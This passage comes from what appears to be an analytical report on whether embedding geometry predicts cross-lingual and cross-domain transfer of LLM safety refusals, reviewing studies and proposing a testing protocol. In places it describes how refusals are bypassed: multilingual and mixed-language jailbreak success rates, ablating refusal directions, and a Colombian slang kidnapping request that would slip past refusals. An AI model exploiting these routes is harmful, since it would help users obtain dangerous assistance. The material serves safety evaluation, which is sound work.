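| Share of web text | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Family | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Geography | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.36 | −0.15 | 0.17 |
| Syntax | 0.01 | −0.13 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Token overlap | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.29 | −0.14 | 0.17 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.28 | −0.47 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.20 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

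Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that a language's share of web text best predicted transfer, with significant, moderate correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 for every model except the two Aya models. Similarity between sentences predicted transfer only in the Gemma models, and none of the three measures of linguistic similarity was a significant predictor.

The table supports this conclusion less well than the text suggests. For the chat version of Gemma, the correlation with web text is only 0.30, which is outside the stated range. The paper's threshold for significance is a p-value below 0.01. With 16 languages, that requires a rank correlation of about 0.63, and only the correlation of 0.67 for sentence similarity in the base version of Gemma is that high. A correlation of 0.30 would need more than 70 independent observations to be significant. Perhaps the researchers counted several measurements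 of each language separately.

Language family also correlated more strongly than the paper's conclusion implies. Its correlation is positive in all six models, and on average only slightly below that of web text. With so few languages, the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence that family doesn't matter.

The two Aya models may be exceptions because their developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages, including all but one of the 16 tested here. This probably reduced the differences between languages and made the amount of web text in a language a poor guide to how well the models handled it.

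Neplenbroek and colleagues didn't exactly replicate Li and colleagues' study. They replaced retrieval with average cosine similarity, which can be high even for unrelated sentences. The failure of average cosine similarity in four models is therefore weak evidence about whether retrieval would have failed.

The two studies also measured improvement differently. Li and colleagues used the percentage fall in toxicity, so a language that went from 0.6 to 0.3 improved as much as one that went from 0.4 to 0.2. Neplenbroek and colleagues used the change in the score itself, which would make the first language's improvement larger. Languages can therefore rank differently under the two measures.

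A lower toxicity score may also come from worse writing. After training to reduce toxicity, the chat version of Llama 3.1 more often switched out of the prompt's language. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only continuations in the prompt's language, which removes the most obvious form of this problem. Both studies also found that some models wrote less fluently after training, and barely coherent text is unlikely to read as toxic.

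### What five languages can show

The evidence on refusals comes from even fewer languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova's study of Qwen2.5-14B, gives both a silhouette score and a compliance rate for five languages. It also lists their resource classes, which range from 0 (least data and tools) to 5 (most).

| Language | Resource class | Rank by separation (1 = clearest) | Rank by compliance (1 = lowest) |
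|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Yoruba | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Tajik | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If d is the difference between a language's two ranks, the rank correlation for n languages is

1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The ranks differ by 1 for both Tajik and Bashkir, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Clearer separation goes with lower compliance, so the correlation between separation and compliance is −0.9.

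This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it covers only five languages. Five languages can be ranked in 120 ways. Five of those rankings agree with the compliance ranking at least this well, and another five disagree with it just as strongly. If separation and compliance were unrelated, the chance of a correlation at least this far from zero in either direction would therefore be 10 in 120, or about 8%. English also contributes a lot to the result, although a forecast of transfer from English doesn't need to predict English itself. Without English, the correlation is −0.8, and the chance of one at least that strong rises to a third.

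Resource class predicts compliance slightly better than separation does. Its rank correlation with compliance is −0.97, accounting for the tie between Tajik and Bashkir. A developer could have looked up the classes without running the model.

### Data size as a rival explanation

The most obvious confounder is the amount of training text in a language, since a shortage could weaken both geometry and refusals, making them rise and fall together. In mGPT, the four languages with the smallest falls in toxicity were also the four with the least training text. Lemofouet and colleagues found the same pattern more widely in their review, where safety training mainly helped languages well represented in a model's original training data.

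Developers know how much text they used, so a geometric measurement is useful to them only if it adds to what that amount already predicts. One way to check is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely two quantities are related after removing the part of each that a third one predicts. For geometry g, safety transfer s and data size d, it is

(r_gs − r_gd r_sd) / √((1 − r_gd²)(1 − r_sd²))

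where r_gs is the ordinary correlation between geometry and transfer, and the other two are defined similarly. Suppose geometry correlates at 0.73 with transfer and at 0.8 with data size, and data size correlates at 0.7 with transfer. The partial correlation is then (0.73 − 0.56)/√(0.36 × 0.51), or about 0.40. Geometry would still add something, but much less than 0.73 suggests. With 17 languages, the 95% interval would run from −0.12 to 0.75, so the study couldn't tell whether geometry added anything.

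*Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) tested a task unrelated to safety: how well models trained to label sentences in one language's research papers did in another language. In partial correlations that controlled for how well each model did in its training language, linguistic proximity had no significant relationship with transfer. Similarity in the structure of the papers was a better predictor. The 72 language pairs come from only nine languages, so they provide less information than 72 independent observations.

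A positive partial correlation would still not prove that geometry causes transfer. Outside researchers usually have to estimate a model's training data from Common Crawl, and that estimate may be inaccurate. Geometry could then predict transfer better than the Common Crawl estimate simply because it reflects how much text the model was actually trained on. In that case, geometry would be useful to an outside auditor but not to the developer, who already knows the training data.

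General ability is another predictor that competes with geometry. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.70 between models' general accuracy in ten languages and their rates of unsafe answers. This is about as strong as the relationship between retrieval and toxicity in mGPT, and measuring accuracy requires only ordinary test questions.

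The choice of judge can also create a misleading correlation. Ivanova judged answers with WildGuard, which is less reliable outside English, so Ifebi and colleagues translated answers into English before giving them to the same judge. If a judge counts garbled Bashkir as compliance, a shortage of Bashkir text will raise the measured compliance rate even when the model's answers don't help the user.

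Pooling results from several models can reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose one model has alignment scores of 0.8 and 0.9 for two languages and refuses 40% and 50% of harmful requests in them. A second model has scores of 0.3 and 0.4 and refuses 70% and 80%. Better alignment goes with more refusals within each model, but with fewer across all four results. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) found such reversals, known as Simpson's paradox, on ordinary tasks in African languages, and therefore calculated correlations separately for each model and task.

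### Models that are less safe in English

Geometry is supposed to predict how far English safety training carries over to other languages. Most studies of refusals compare languages in finished chat models, whose refusal rates also depend on any safety training they received in other languages and on how well they refuse in English. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the same model before and after English-only training.

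In some finished models, closeness to English would predict the wrong ranking of languages by safety. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested attempts to get round models' refusals and found that xAI's Grok complied most often in English (22.0%) and least often in Bengali (12.3%). The researchers checked whether the model had misunderstood requests in low-resource languages, but this explained only 2.2% of cases, and correcting for it changed success rates by less than one percentage point.

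This result means that a developer can't predict a model's refusal rate in a language solely from how closely that language's embeddings align with English. It doesn't refute the claim that geometry predicts transfer, because nobody outside xAI knows what safety training Grok received in Bengali.

### Safety classifiers

Some developers protect chat assistants with a separate classifier that labels requests as safe or unsafe. These classifiers are convenient for testing transfer because researchers can train them on chosen languages with little compute. But such tests measure only whether the classifier detects harm, not whether a chat model refuses.

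In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) used geometry to choose the training languages. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, averaged each language's embeddings, and sorted the languages into eight clusters. They then trained one classifier on Hindi and another on Chinese, and tested both on six languages from the Hindi cluster and six from the Chinese cluster. The scores are F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of warnings that were correct.

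| Test languages | Trained on Hindi | Trained on Chinese | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi's cluster | 86.3 | 82.7 | 87.6 |
| Chinese's cluster | 85.1 | 85.8 | 87.4 |

Training on a language from the same cluster gave better results in both cases, by 3.6 points for Hindi's cluster and 0.8 for Chinese's. Hindi was also the better training language overall, so the fairest estimate of the benefit from sharing a cluster is the average of the two differences, about 2.2 points. This benefit is small but supports using geometry to predict transfer. However, it is hard to separate from the effect of language family, because Hindi's cluster consists of South Asian languages, many closely related to Hindi.

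For Sindhi, also in Hindi's cluster, training on Hindi worked as well as training on Sindhi (86.1 compared with 85.6). Linguistic distance from English was a weaker predictor. The main classifier was trained on 13 languages, including English and German, but it did worse in Icelandic, a Germanic language that uses the Latin alphabet, than in most of the other low-resource languages tested. Bansal and Mishra attribute this to Icelandic's complex word endings, which cause words to be split into many tokens.

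*OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) used alignment to choose a layer. Its U-Score is the average cosine similarity between sentences and their translations, minus the average similarity between sentences that are not translations of each other. The subtraction removes the similarity that all sentences share. In the earlier three-sentence example, the average similarity between translations was about 0.95, but the U-Score was 0.005.

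In Llama-3.3-70B, the U-Score was highest at layer 57. A harm classifier trained on hidden states from that layer was 73.4% accurate on four collections of toxic and harmless text. Classifiers trained on layers 10, 75 and the last layer scored 64.4%, 68.3% and 59.1%. This fits the idea that harm detection transfers best where languages are best aligned. But middle layers also tend to represent meaning better than early or late ones, even within one language. A comparison of layers 50 to 65 would be more informative.

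*LASA* (2026) applied a similar idea to a chat model's own safety training. It looked for the layer where hidden states depended most on meaning and least on language, and trained the model to be safe using its states at that layer. This substantially improved safety in low-resource languages absent from the training. Together with the OMNIGUARD result, it suggests that alignment between languages is useful for deciding where in a model to intervene, which is a separate question from whether it can rank languages by risk.

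OMNIGUARD doesn't test that question directly. Verma, Hines and colleagues compared the classifier's accuracy in each language with Llama's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones in that language, not with the language's U-Score. The two accuracies were generally correlated, which again points to general ability as a predictor. But harm detection was sometimes fairly accurate even in languages where the model was close to guessing on film reviews.

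One test compared natural languages with 20 artificial ones made by encoding English, for example by shifting every letter three places along the alphabet. The encoded texts had much lower U-Scores, and the classifier was right 73.1% of the time on them, compared with 86.2% for natural languages. Alignment and accuracy fell together, but the model also understands encoded text far less well, which could itself explain the lower accuracy. Among natural languages, accuracy fell only from 88.3% in high-resource languages to 85.6% in low-resource ones, which leaves little difference for alignment to explain.

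### Belarusian as a hard case

Belarusian is useful for comparing the predictors because it has relatively little text but is closely related to Russian, which has a great deal. Belarusian has about five million native speakers, and most media and education in Belarus use Russian. Qwen2.5-14B complied with about a quarter of harmful requests in Belarusian, but with well over half in Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik.

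The number of speakers is a poor predictor, since Yoruba has 47 million. Linguistic distance from English is also a poor predictor, since Belarusian and Tajik are both Indo-European languages written in Cyrillic, but their compliance rates differ by 67 percentage points. The geometry of harmful prompts correctly singled out Belarusian, which was the closest of the four languages to English in both separation and refusal direction. But Ivanova needed harmful prompts in Belarusian to measure this, and anyone who has those can test the refusals directly. We don't know whether retrieval with harmless sentences would also have singled out Belarusian.

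One conjecture is that the model understands Belarusian partly through Russian, and that refusals learned in English reach Belarusian the same way. Tajik seems to be evidence against this, because it is largely mutually intelligible with Persian but has almost no protection. Script may explain the difference, because Belarusian and Russian are both written in Cyrillic and share many tokens, whereas Tajik is usually written in Cyrillic and Persian in the Arabic script.

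The amount of Belarusian text may explain the result without any contribution from Russian. Belarusian is in the same resource class as Thai, and Wang and colleagues found a compliance rate of 21.0% for Thai in a smaller Qwen model. Tajik and Bashkir are two classes lower. The cleanest test would be to train two small models on the same amount of Belarusian, one with Russian text and one without, give both the same English refusal training, and compare their refusals in Belarusian. For Tajik, researchers could convert harmful requests to the Persian script and see whether an existing model refuses more of them. The conversion would be imperfect because Persian script leaves out most short vowels.

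### A test that could separate geometry from data size

A better test would apply the design of Li and colleagues to refusals and cover many more languages.

1. Before any safety training, measure retrieval accuracy between English and each language using harmless sentences. Record how much text the model saw in each language and how well it answers ordinary questions.
2. Train the model to refuse harmful requests using English examples only.
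3. In every language, measure how much refusals of harmful requests increase, along with refusals of similar harmless ones. Use translations checked by native speakers, and separate answers that show the model didn't understand the request.
4. Predict the increase from data size, general ability and distance from English. Then add retrieval accuracy and see whether the predictions improve.

The fourth step should use held-out language families. For example, researchers would fit the prediction without any Slavic languages and test it on those languages. They would then repeat this for every other family. If they held out only one language at a time, the prediction for Portuguese could rely on Spanish, and retrieval might appear to work only because it identifies closely related languages.

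A study would need about 50 independent languages to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.40, and more than that if some of the languages are related. Neuwinger and colleagues tested 60 languages, which is close to the number needed. With 60 languages, a correlation of 0.73 would have a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.83. Their templates for harmful requests also make test material easier to produce, since they can be filled in more than 57,000 distinct ways in Amharic alone.

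The model also has to fail often enough to give the test something to predict. Qwen3.5-27B almost never complied in any of those languages, so no measurement could usefully rank them. Olmo-3.1-32B complied far more often outside English, so it would be a better choice for a first comparison. The full test would have to start from a version of the model without its existing safety training.

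## Subject matter and culture as a second source of failure

Refusals vary with the subject of a request as well as its language. A domain is a body of text that shares a subject, a style or a setting, such as medical leaflets, drug slang or Colombian crime reporting. Each category of harm, such as fraud or self-harm, is also a domain.

Safety behaviour can fail because of the language or, independently, because of the subject matter. Even in English, where there is no cross-lingual gap, models refuse some kinds of harmful request more reliably than others. A model may also match Spanish to English well on encyclopaedia sentences and still misread Spanish drug slang.

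Domains are harder to compare than languages. Bilingual sentence retrieval relies on matching each sentence to its translation, but a sentence about tax fraud has no equivalent about self-harm. Researchers instead test whether a harmfulness direction or classifier from one domain works on another.

### Parliamentary, encyclopaedic and medical text

The 2018 study by Søgaard and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that a difference in domain can spoil the match between two closely related languages. They trained word vectors on European Parliament proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, each in English and Spanish and cut to 1.1 million sentences. They then ran the dictionary-free method on all nine English-Spanish pairs of collections.

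The method worked in the three combinations where both collections came from the same domain. In the other six, accuracy was close to zero. The languages, the number of sentences and the training settings stayed the same, so the change of domain must have caused the drop. This is probably because words have different neighbours in different domains. "Solution" occurs near "injection" in medical documents and near "compromise" in parliamentary debates.

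However, the near-zero scores exaggerate how far the spaces had diverged. Procrustes reached decent accuracy in many of the combinations when given a dictionary of identically spelled words. The spaces were still similar enough in shape for a rotation to align them once some words were matched, so part of the failure came from the dictionary-free method.

The researchers also measured how similar two collections were by translating the words of one language into the other and comparing word frequencies. A developer could do this without embeddings, so word frequencies are an obvious alternative to geometry for predicting failures between domains, much as the amount of text is for predicting failures between languages.

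### Why small languages have narrow corpora

A language with little text often has text on only a few subjects. Vulić and colleagues point out that a few contributors may write most of a small Wikipedia, or a program may generate it. They call the resulting imbalance topical skew. It makes the two sources of failure hard to separate, since a language with little text may match English badly only because that text covers different subjects.

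A narrow range of topics did little harm by itself. In the comparison of Spanish and Basque, using only articles that exist in both Wikipedias hardly changed the Spanish score, although the English vectors still came from the whole English Wikipedia. Restricting Bengali and Urdu to shared articles raised the Bengali score from 0.076 to 0.108 and the Urdu score from 0.093 to 0.112.

This doesn't contradict the 2018 result, because all the text in these tests came from encyclopaedias, which differ from one another much less than a parliamentary debate differs from a medical leaflet. The control also removed every article that exists in only one of the two languages, and local subjects are most likely to appear in those articles. The control is therefore weak evidence about harms specific to one culture.

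### One harm signal or many

Inside a single model, a general harmfulness direction could cover every subject, or each category of harm could have its own. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, compared 11 categories in three models. For each category they wrote 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones matched in topic and form, and computed the difference between the average hidden states, v_c. They computed a general difference, v_g, from pairs pooled across all categories. They then removed the shared part:

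r_c = v_c − (v_c · u) u, where u = v_g / ‖v_g‖

If u is (1, 0) and the difference for hate speech is (3, 2), the remainder is (0, 2).

The researchers added each remainder to the hidden states of harmless requests and asked each model whether the request could cause harm. If the remainder represented only the topic, the models should have kept answering "No", but for hate speech and adult content they often switched to "Certainly". The effect was smaller for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy, and weak or absent for the other five categories, including malware and fraud. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in all three models.

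A general direction therefore leaves out some of what these models represent as harmful about hate speech. It may still detect hateful requests, because the shared part (the 3 in the example) can be enough.

Recognising harm in a category also didn't guarantee refusal. In Qwen2.5-7B, the hate-speech remainder raised the share of "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless requests. For illegal activity, the figures were 5.1 points and 7.1%.

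Refusal directions differ between subjects too. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including some unrelated to harm, such as declining an incomplete request. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions estimated from different samples of prompts for the same kind of refusal were much more similar, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences.

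The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that each model no longer refused after the researchers removed a direction from it.

| Source of the direction | Qwen | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 6.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Crime | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| All 11 kinds pooled | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

Removing a direction learned from one domain usually left most refusals intact, but removing the pooled direction did not. However, adding almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse most prompts, including harmless ones. A direction learned from one subject can therefore trigger refusals on another, even if the model doesn't normally rely on that direction there.

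Park and colleagues' matched pairs show a shared harm signal with additions for some categories. They are better evidence than *Death by a Thousand Directions* (Shah, Angeline and colleagues, 2025), which seems to show that harm is nearly the same direction in every domain. That study trained classifiers for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the combined squared length of the 55 classifier directions. But every classifier used the same ten harmless prompts for comparison, so anything unusual about those ten would appear in all 55 directions. Average accuracy also fell from 0.90 on similar data to 0.65 on a new set of harmful requests and school mathematics problems, which should be easy to tell apart.

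### Harm classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Studies report very different results for harm classifiers on new collections of prompts. *False Sense of Security* trained classifiers on the hidden states of seven models. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on familiar data but correctly labelled only 0% to 43% of the harmful prompts in two new collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, computed a direction from 100 AdvBench prompts and 100 harmless ones. This method had an average AUC of 0.982 across 12 small models on a test set that included HarmBench and two other new collections.

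Sentence form probably explains part of the difference. One of the two harmful collections used for training in *False Sense of Security* consisted of questions, while the harmless training prompts were instructions. A harmful instruction may therefore have looked harmless to the classifiers trained on those questions, which did worst. In another test, the researchers replaced only the dangerous part of harmful prompts, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers correctly labelled only 21% to 37% of these AdvBench and HarmBench sentences as harmless, but 83% to 100% after the sentences were rephrased.

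Llorente-Saguer's prompts contained a similar clue. AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and the harmless prompts usually don't, so checking for one would have separated the two sets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation before running the test.

The two studies also report different measures. If everything in a new collection scores lower, accuracy can fall sharply while the AUC stays high, because only accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) confirms that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't carry over to another. On a separate set of prompts, its classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

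A request's subject can shift its score in the same way that its language does. In the same-topic pairs that Schwarz tested, the harmful request scored higher than the legitimate one 83% to 93% of the time. The AUC, which also compares requests from different topics, was generally lower. Suppose a harmful chemistry request scores 5 and a legitimate one scores 4, while a harmful fraud request scores 2 and a legitimate one scores 1. The harmful request scores higher within each topic, but the AUC is only 0.75 because the harmful fraud request scores below the legitimate chemistry request. Any single threshold would either block the legitimate chemistry request or allow the harmful fraud request.

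*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives the best estimate of the usual loss. It used 18 datasets, repeatedly training classifiers on 17 and testing them on the one left out. Ordinary testing, which draws training and test prompts from the same datasets, overstated the AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. This loss is substantial but much smaller than the collapse in *False Sense of Security*.

All of these tests changed the dataset, but only some changed the subject. AdvBench and HarmBench cover many of the same crimes, so moving between them mostly tests whether a classifier works on prompts written in a new style. A better test would train the classifier on fraud prompts and test it on self-harm prompts written by the same people. For now, developers of such classifiers don't assume that one trained on one subject will work on another. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber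 Misuse* (2026) states that extending its classifiers to biological weapons would require separate training data, policies and evaluations.

### Safety training on one kind of harm

Narrow training can change behaviour on other subjects. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) measured the rate of harmful answers to 52 requests about cybercrime. The rate fell from 89.2% before safety training to 24–39% in four models trained narrowly on harassment, and to 10–22% in four trained narrowly on illegal activities. The second group may have done better because cybercrime is closer to other illegal activities than to harassment, or because its training included similar requests.

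The researchers left out copyright requests because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them. In the government institutes' joint test, however, copyright refusals had been among the strongest. A harm category's name is therefore a poor guide to how well a model is protected, because the results depend heavily on which prompts represent the category.

The evidence is thinner here than for languages. Li and colleagues compared retrieval with the fall in toxicity across 17 languages, but there seems to be no equivalent test for domains. Researchers have no agreed measure of the distance between two domains, and most of the experiments use only English.

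### Geometric markers from familiar data

The closest work to predicting failure on unfamiliar subjects is in image recognition. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained networks to recognise ten kinds of object and measured the geometry of the networks' representations of them. They then tested how well a new linear classifier could use those representations to recognise other objects. Networks with almost the same accuracy on the familiar objects differed greatly on the new objects, and two geometric markers predicted which networks would do well.

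The markers come from a formula for the number of dimensions needed to separate P classes:

N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

D and R are the effective dimension and spread of each class. Ψ, called utility, lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the network compresses its classes inefficiently. A smaller D makes the familiar classes easier to separate, but networks with a smaller D did worse on new classes. The researchers suggest that these networks had become too specialised. If the same were true of harmful requests, a model could separate standard test prompts clearly but detect unfamiliar harms poorly, and the silhouette score would then be misleading.

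They also tried the markers on published networks that came in two versions. The markers correctly predicted which version would do better on a new dataset in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Choosing the version with higher accuracy on familiar images would have been right in about 32% of the same comparisons. The paper gives 37% for this method, but that figure seems to cover a larger set of networks.

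These findings may not apply to language models. For the three vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, the markers were right in only 12 of 27 comparisons. When the objects were familiar but the images were blurred or noisy, ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. The researchers also trained a new classifier for each new task, so they measured whether the necessary information was present. A chat model isn't retrained before it encounters an unfamiliar harm. At best, the markers might predict when a harm signal is missing, but not when it is present and scores too low to cause a refusal.

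### A local crime in a well-aligned language

In Colombia, a "paseo millonario" ("millionaire's ride") is a robbery in which kidnappers, often in a taxi, force a passenger to withdraw money from cash machines. Suppose someone asks a small model in Spanish how to arrange a paseo millonario for a tourist. If the model hasn't learned the phrase's Colombian meaning, it may plan a luxury outing. Even if it has, it may not associate the phrase with kidnapping strongly enough to refuse.

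Spanish is usually well aligned with English, so the standard measurements would probably all look reassuring.

| Measurement | Likely result | Why it misses the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with FLORES sentences | High | The sentences contain little or no crime slang |
| Cosine between Spanish and English harmfulness directions | High | The prompts name crimes plainly |
| AUC and average harmfulness score | Normal | They come from the same plain prompts |
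| Refusal rate on translated requests | High | The translator writes "secuestrar" (kidnap) |

Parallel test sets hide the failure because they are written first in English. They include only harms that the English writers thought of, and translators tend to describe those harms in standard words. Adding a few local requests may not help if the developer looks only at the average. If a model complies with 2 of 200 translated requests and all 5 local ones, its overall compliance rate rises only from 1% to 3.4%. A judge that reads answers in English translation could also mistake the reply for harmless travel advice.

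There is some evidence that figurative language causes such errors. In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) trained classifiers on two collections of English posts. The best AUCs for four small models were 0.92 to 0.97 on the collection with plainer language and 0.70 to 0.82 on the other. The self-harm posts that the classifiers missed in the second collection mostly used figurative language, mentioned pop culture, or concerned news or legal matters. These classifiers had trained on similar posts, so a classifier trained only on plain requests might do even worse.

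Safety also depends on local knowledge. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case where GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. They also report that literally translated training data made a content filter for Singapore less accurate. Oppong and colleagues found that localised wording had a small effect, but this is weak evidence about Spanish because refusals were already rare in the four African languages they studied.

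To find the Colombian failure, a tester first needs someone who knows the slang. The tester could then compare the harmfulness scores of the slang request, the same request in plain Spanish, and a harmless question about how tourists can avoid a paseo millonario. If the plain request scores high and the slang request scores no higher than the harmless question, the problem is the phrase rather than Spanish in general. Asking the model what the phrase means would show whether it doesn't know the meaning or fails to connect it with harm.

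## Using geometric measurements as early warnings

Nobody has yet tested across many languages whether alignment on harmless sentences predicts refusals. A developer can still use geometric measurements to decide which languages to test first, as long as they never skip testing a language because it scored well. The measurements require access to a model's hidden states, so only developers, auditors working with developers, and people studying open models can make them.

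### Ranking languages before release

Before ranking languages by how well they match English, the developer should check that the model refuses reliably in English. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* tested 61 configurations of closed models, many of them the same model with different sampling settings. Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers more often in English than in any other language tested. With such a model, testers who rely on closeness to English could focus on the wrong languages.

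If the English refusals are sound, the developer can proceed as follows.

1. Collect about 100 harmless English sentences with translations into every language, and ask native speakers to check them. FLORES-200 has checked translations for 204 combinations of language and script. For smaller languages, Kargaran and colleagues assembled 103 Bible verses in 1,401 combinations.
2. Compute bilingual sentence retrieval at every layer, first on the original hidden states and then after applying a rotation fitted on other sentences.
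3. Record each language's share of the training text and the model's accuracy on ordinary questions in that language.
4. Translate a small set of harmful prompts and matched harmless ones, perhaps 50 of each, into every language. Compute the AUC and the average harmfulness score along the English direction.
5. Rank the languages by their share of the training text, with the smallest first. Then move up any language with poor retrieval, a low AUC or low harmfulness scores.
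6. Send the languages at the top of the list to native speakers, who write their own harmful requests and read the model's answers.

The first three steps need no harmful prompts. The fourth does, but the model doesn't have to answer them, so no judge is involved.

One way to express a drop in harmfulness scores is to compare it with the gap between harmful and harmless prompts in English:

shift = (H_en − H_ℓ) / (H_en − N_en)

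where H_en and N_en are the average scores of harmful and harmless English prompts, and H_ℓ is the average score of harmful prompts in the other language. If these are 10, 2 and 6, the shift is 0.5, so harmful prompts in that language score halfway between harmful and harmless English ones.

Small differences between languages mean little with samples of about 100 sentences or prompts. A retrieval accuracy of 50% on 100 sentences has a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. An AUC of 0.85 from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts has a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.93.

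The fifth step moves languages up the list but never down, because models often fail to refuse harmful prompts even when their hidden states separate those prompts well from harmless ones. A developer who knows an earlier model's refusal rates could use them to fit a weight for each measurement. But those weights may not suit the new model, since even models from the same family can represent a language quite differently.

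Native speakers should also mix languages in a single request, as many people do in everyday writing, because a ranking of separate languages can't show whether mixing them gets past a model's refusals. In an older study that Lemofouet and colleagues describe, mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's refusals 40% of the time.

### How many weak languages a ranking misses

Suppose a developer supports 40 languages and can pay for native-speaker testing in 12. In 10 of the 40, the model refuses too few harmful requests. The diagnostic's hit rate is the share of these weak languages that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of the other 30 that it flags. All the numbers in this example are invented.

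| Threshold for flagging | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Languages to test | Weak languages found | Weak languages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 10% | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 70% | 17% | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| Loose | 90% | 40% | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| None (test everything) | 100% | 100% | 40 | 10 | 0 |

The medium threshold uses the full budget of 12 languages and misses three weak ones. Choosing 12 at random would miss seven on average, but that comparison overstates the diagnostic's value, because a developer already knows how much text each language has, and this often predicts weakness as well as geometry does. If testing the 12 languages with the least text would find six weak ones, the diagnostic, which finds seven, adds only one.

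The right threshold depends on how much a miss costs. Let C be the cost of missing one weak language, measured in rounds of testing. The total cost is then

number of languages tested + C × number of weak languages missed

The medium threshold costs 12 + 3C and the loose one 21 + C, so the loose one is cheaper once C exceeds 4.5. The medium threshold is cheapest only when C is between 2 and 4.5. If C is above 19, testing all 40 languages is cheapest.

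For a language with millions of speakers, a missed weakness probably costs far more than 19 rounds of testing. The developer should then increase the budget rather than look for a better threshold. Languages with few speakers matter too, because an attacker can translate a request into any of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, recommends covering more languages in tests of deliberate attacks for this reason. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

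Testing a few unflagged languages can reveal weak ones that the diagnostic missed, but finding none in a small sample gives little reassurance. With the medium threshold, 28 languages go unflagged, and three of them are weak. Testing three of the 28 at random would find a weak one only about 30% of the time.

### Testing refusals directly

The budget of 12 is for native-speaker testing, but automated tests cost much less. A developer could machine-translate 100 harmful prompts into all 40 languages and have another model judge the 4,000 answers. A refusal rate of 80% on 100 prompts has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a rate of 40%.

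Measuring separation requires harmful prompts in every language. Once the developer has them, generating and judging the answers takes little extra work and measures refusals directly. For a finished model, the developer should therefore usually run this automated test first. Geometry can then help explain the failures it finds, for example by showing whether harmful prompts score too low. The developer should collect several answers to each prompt, because *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found that the safety of answers varied more between attempts in low-resource languages.

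Geometric measurements are more useful while a model is still in training. Before safety training, there are few refusals to test, but retrieval already works, and Kargaran and colleagues validated their score on models without any chat training. A developer could track each language's alignment during training and use it to decide which languages need their own safety examples.

Geometric measurements are also useful when harmful prompts are scarce or too dangerous to share. The Frontier Model Forum warns that testing models on weapons questions in many languages exposes sensitive prompts to more translators, translation services and annotation platforms, and that each language needs people who are fluent in it and know the technical subject. Harmless sentences from a chemistry textbook carry much less risk and could show whether the model can process technical vocabulary in a language,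 though not whether it would refuse to help with a weapon.

### How reliable automated judges are

Automated tests depend on the accuracy of the judge, which varies by language. In the government institutes' joint test, Vij and colleagues found that the judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Japanese and Telugu had the highest rates, followed by Mandarin Chinese (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%).

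Swahili was among the four languages at or below 5%, so the judge wasn't simply worse in languages with less text. But the rates aren't fully comparable because different institutes annotated different languages. The Cantonese test also left out attempts to trick the model, which caused the most disagreement in the other non-English languages.

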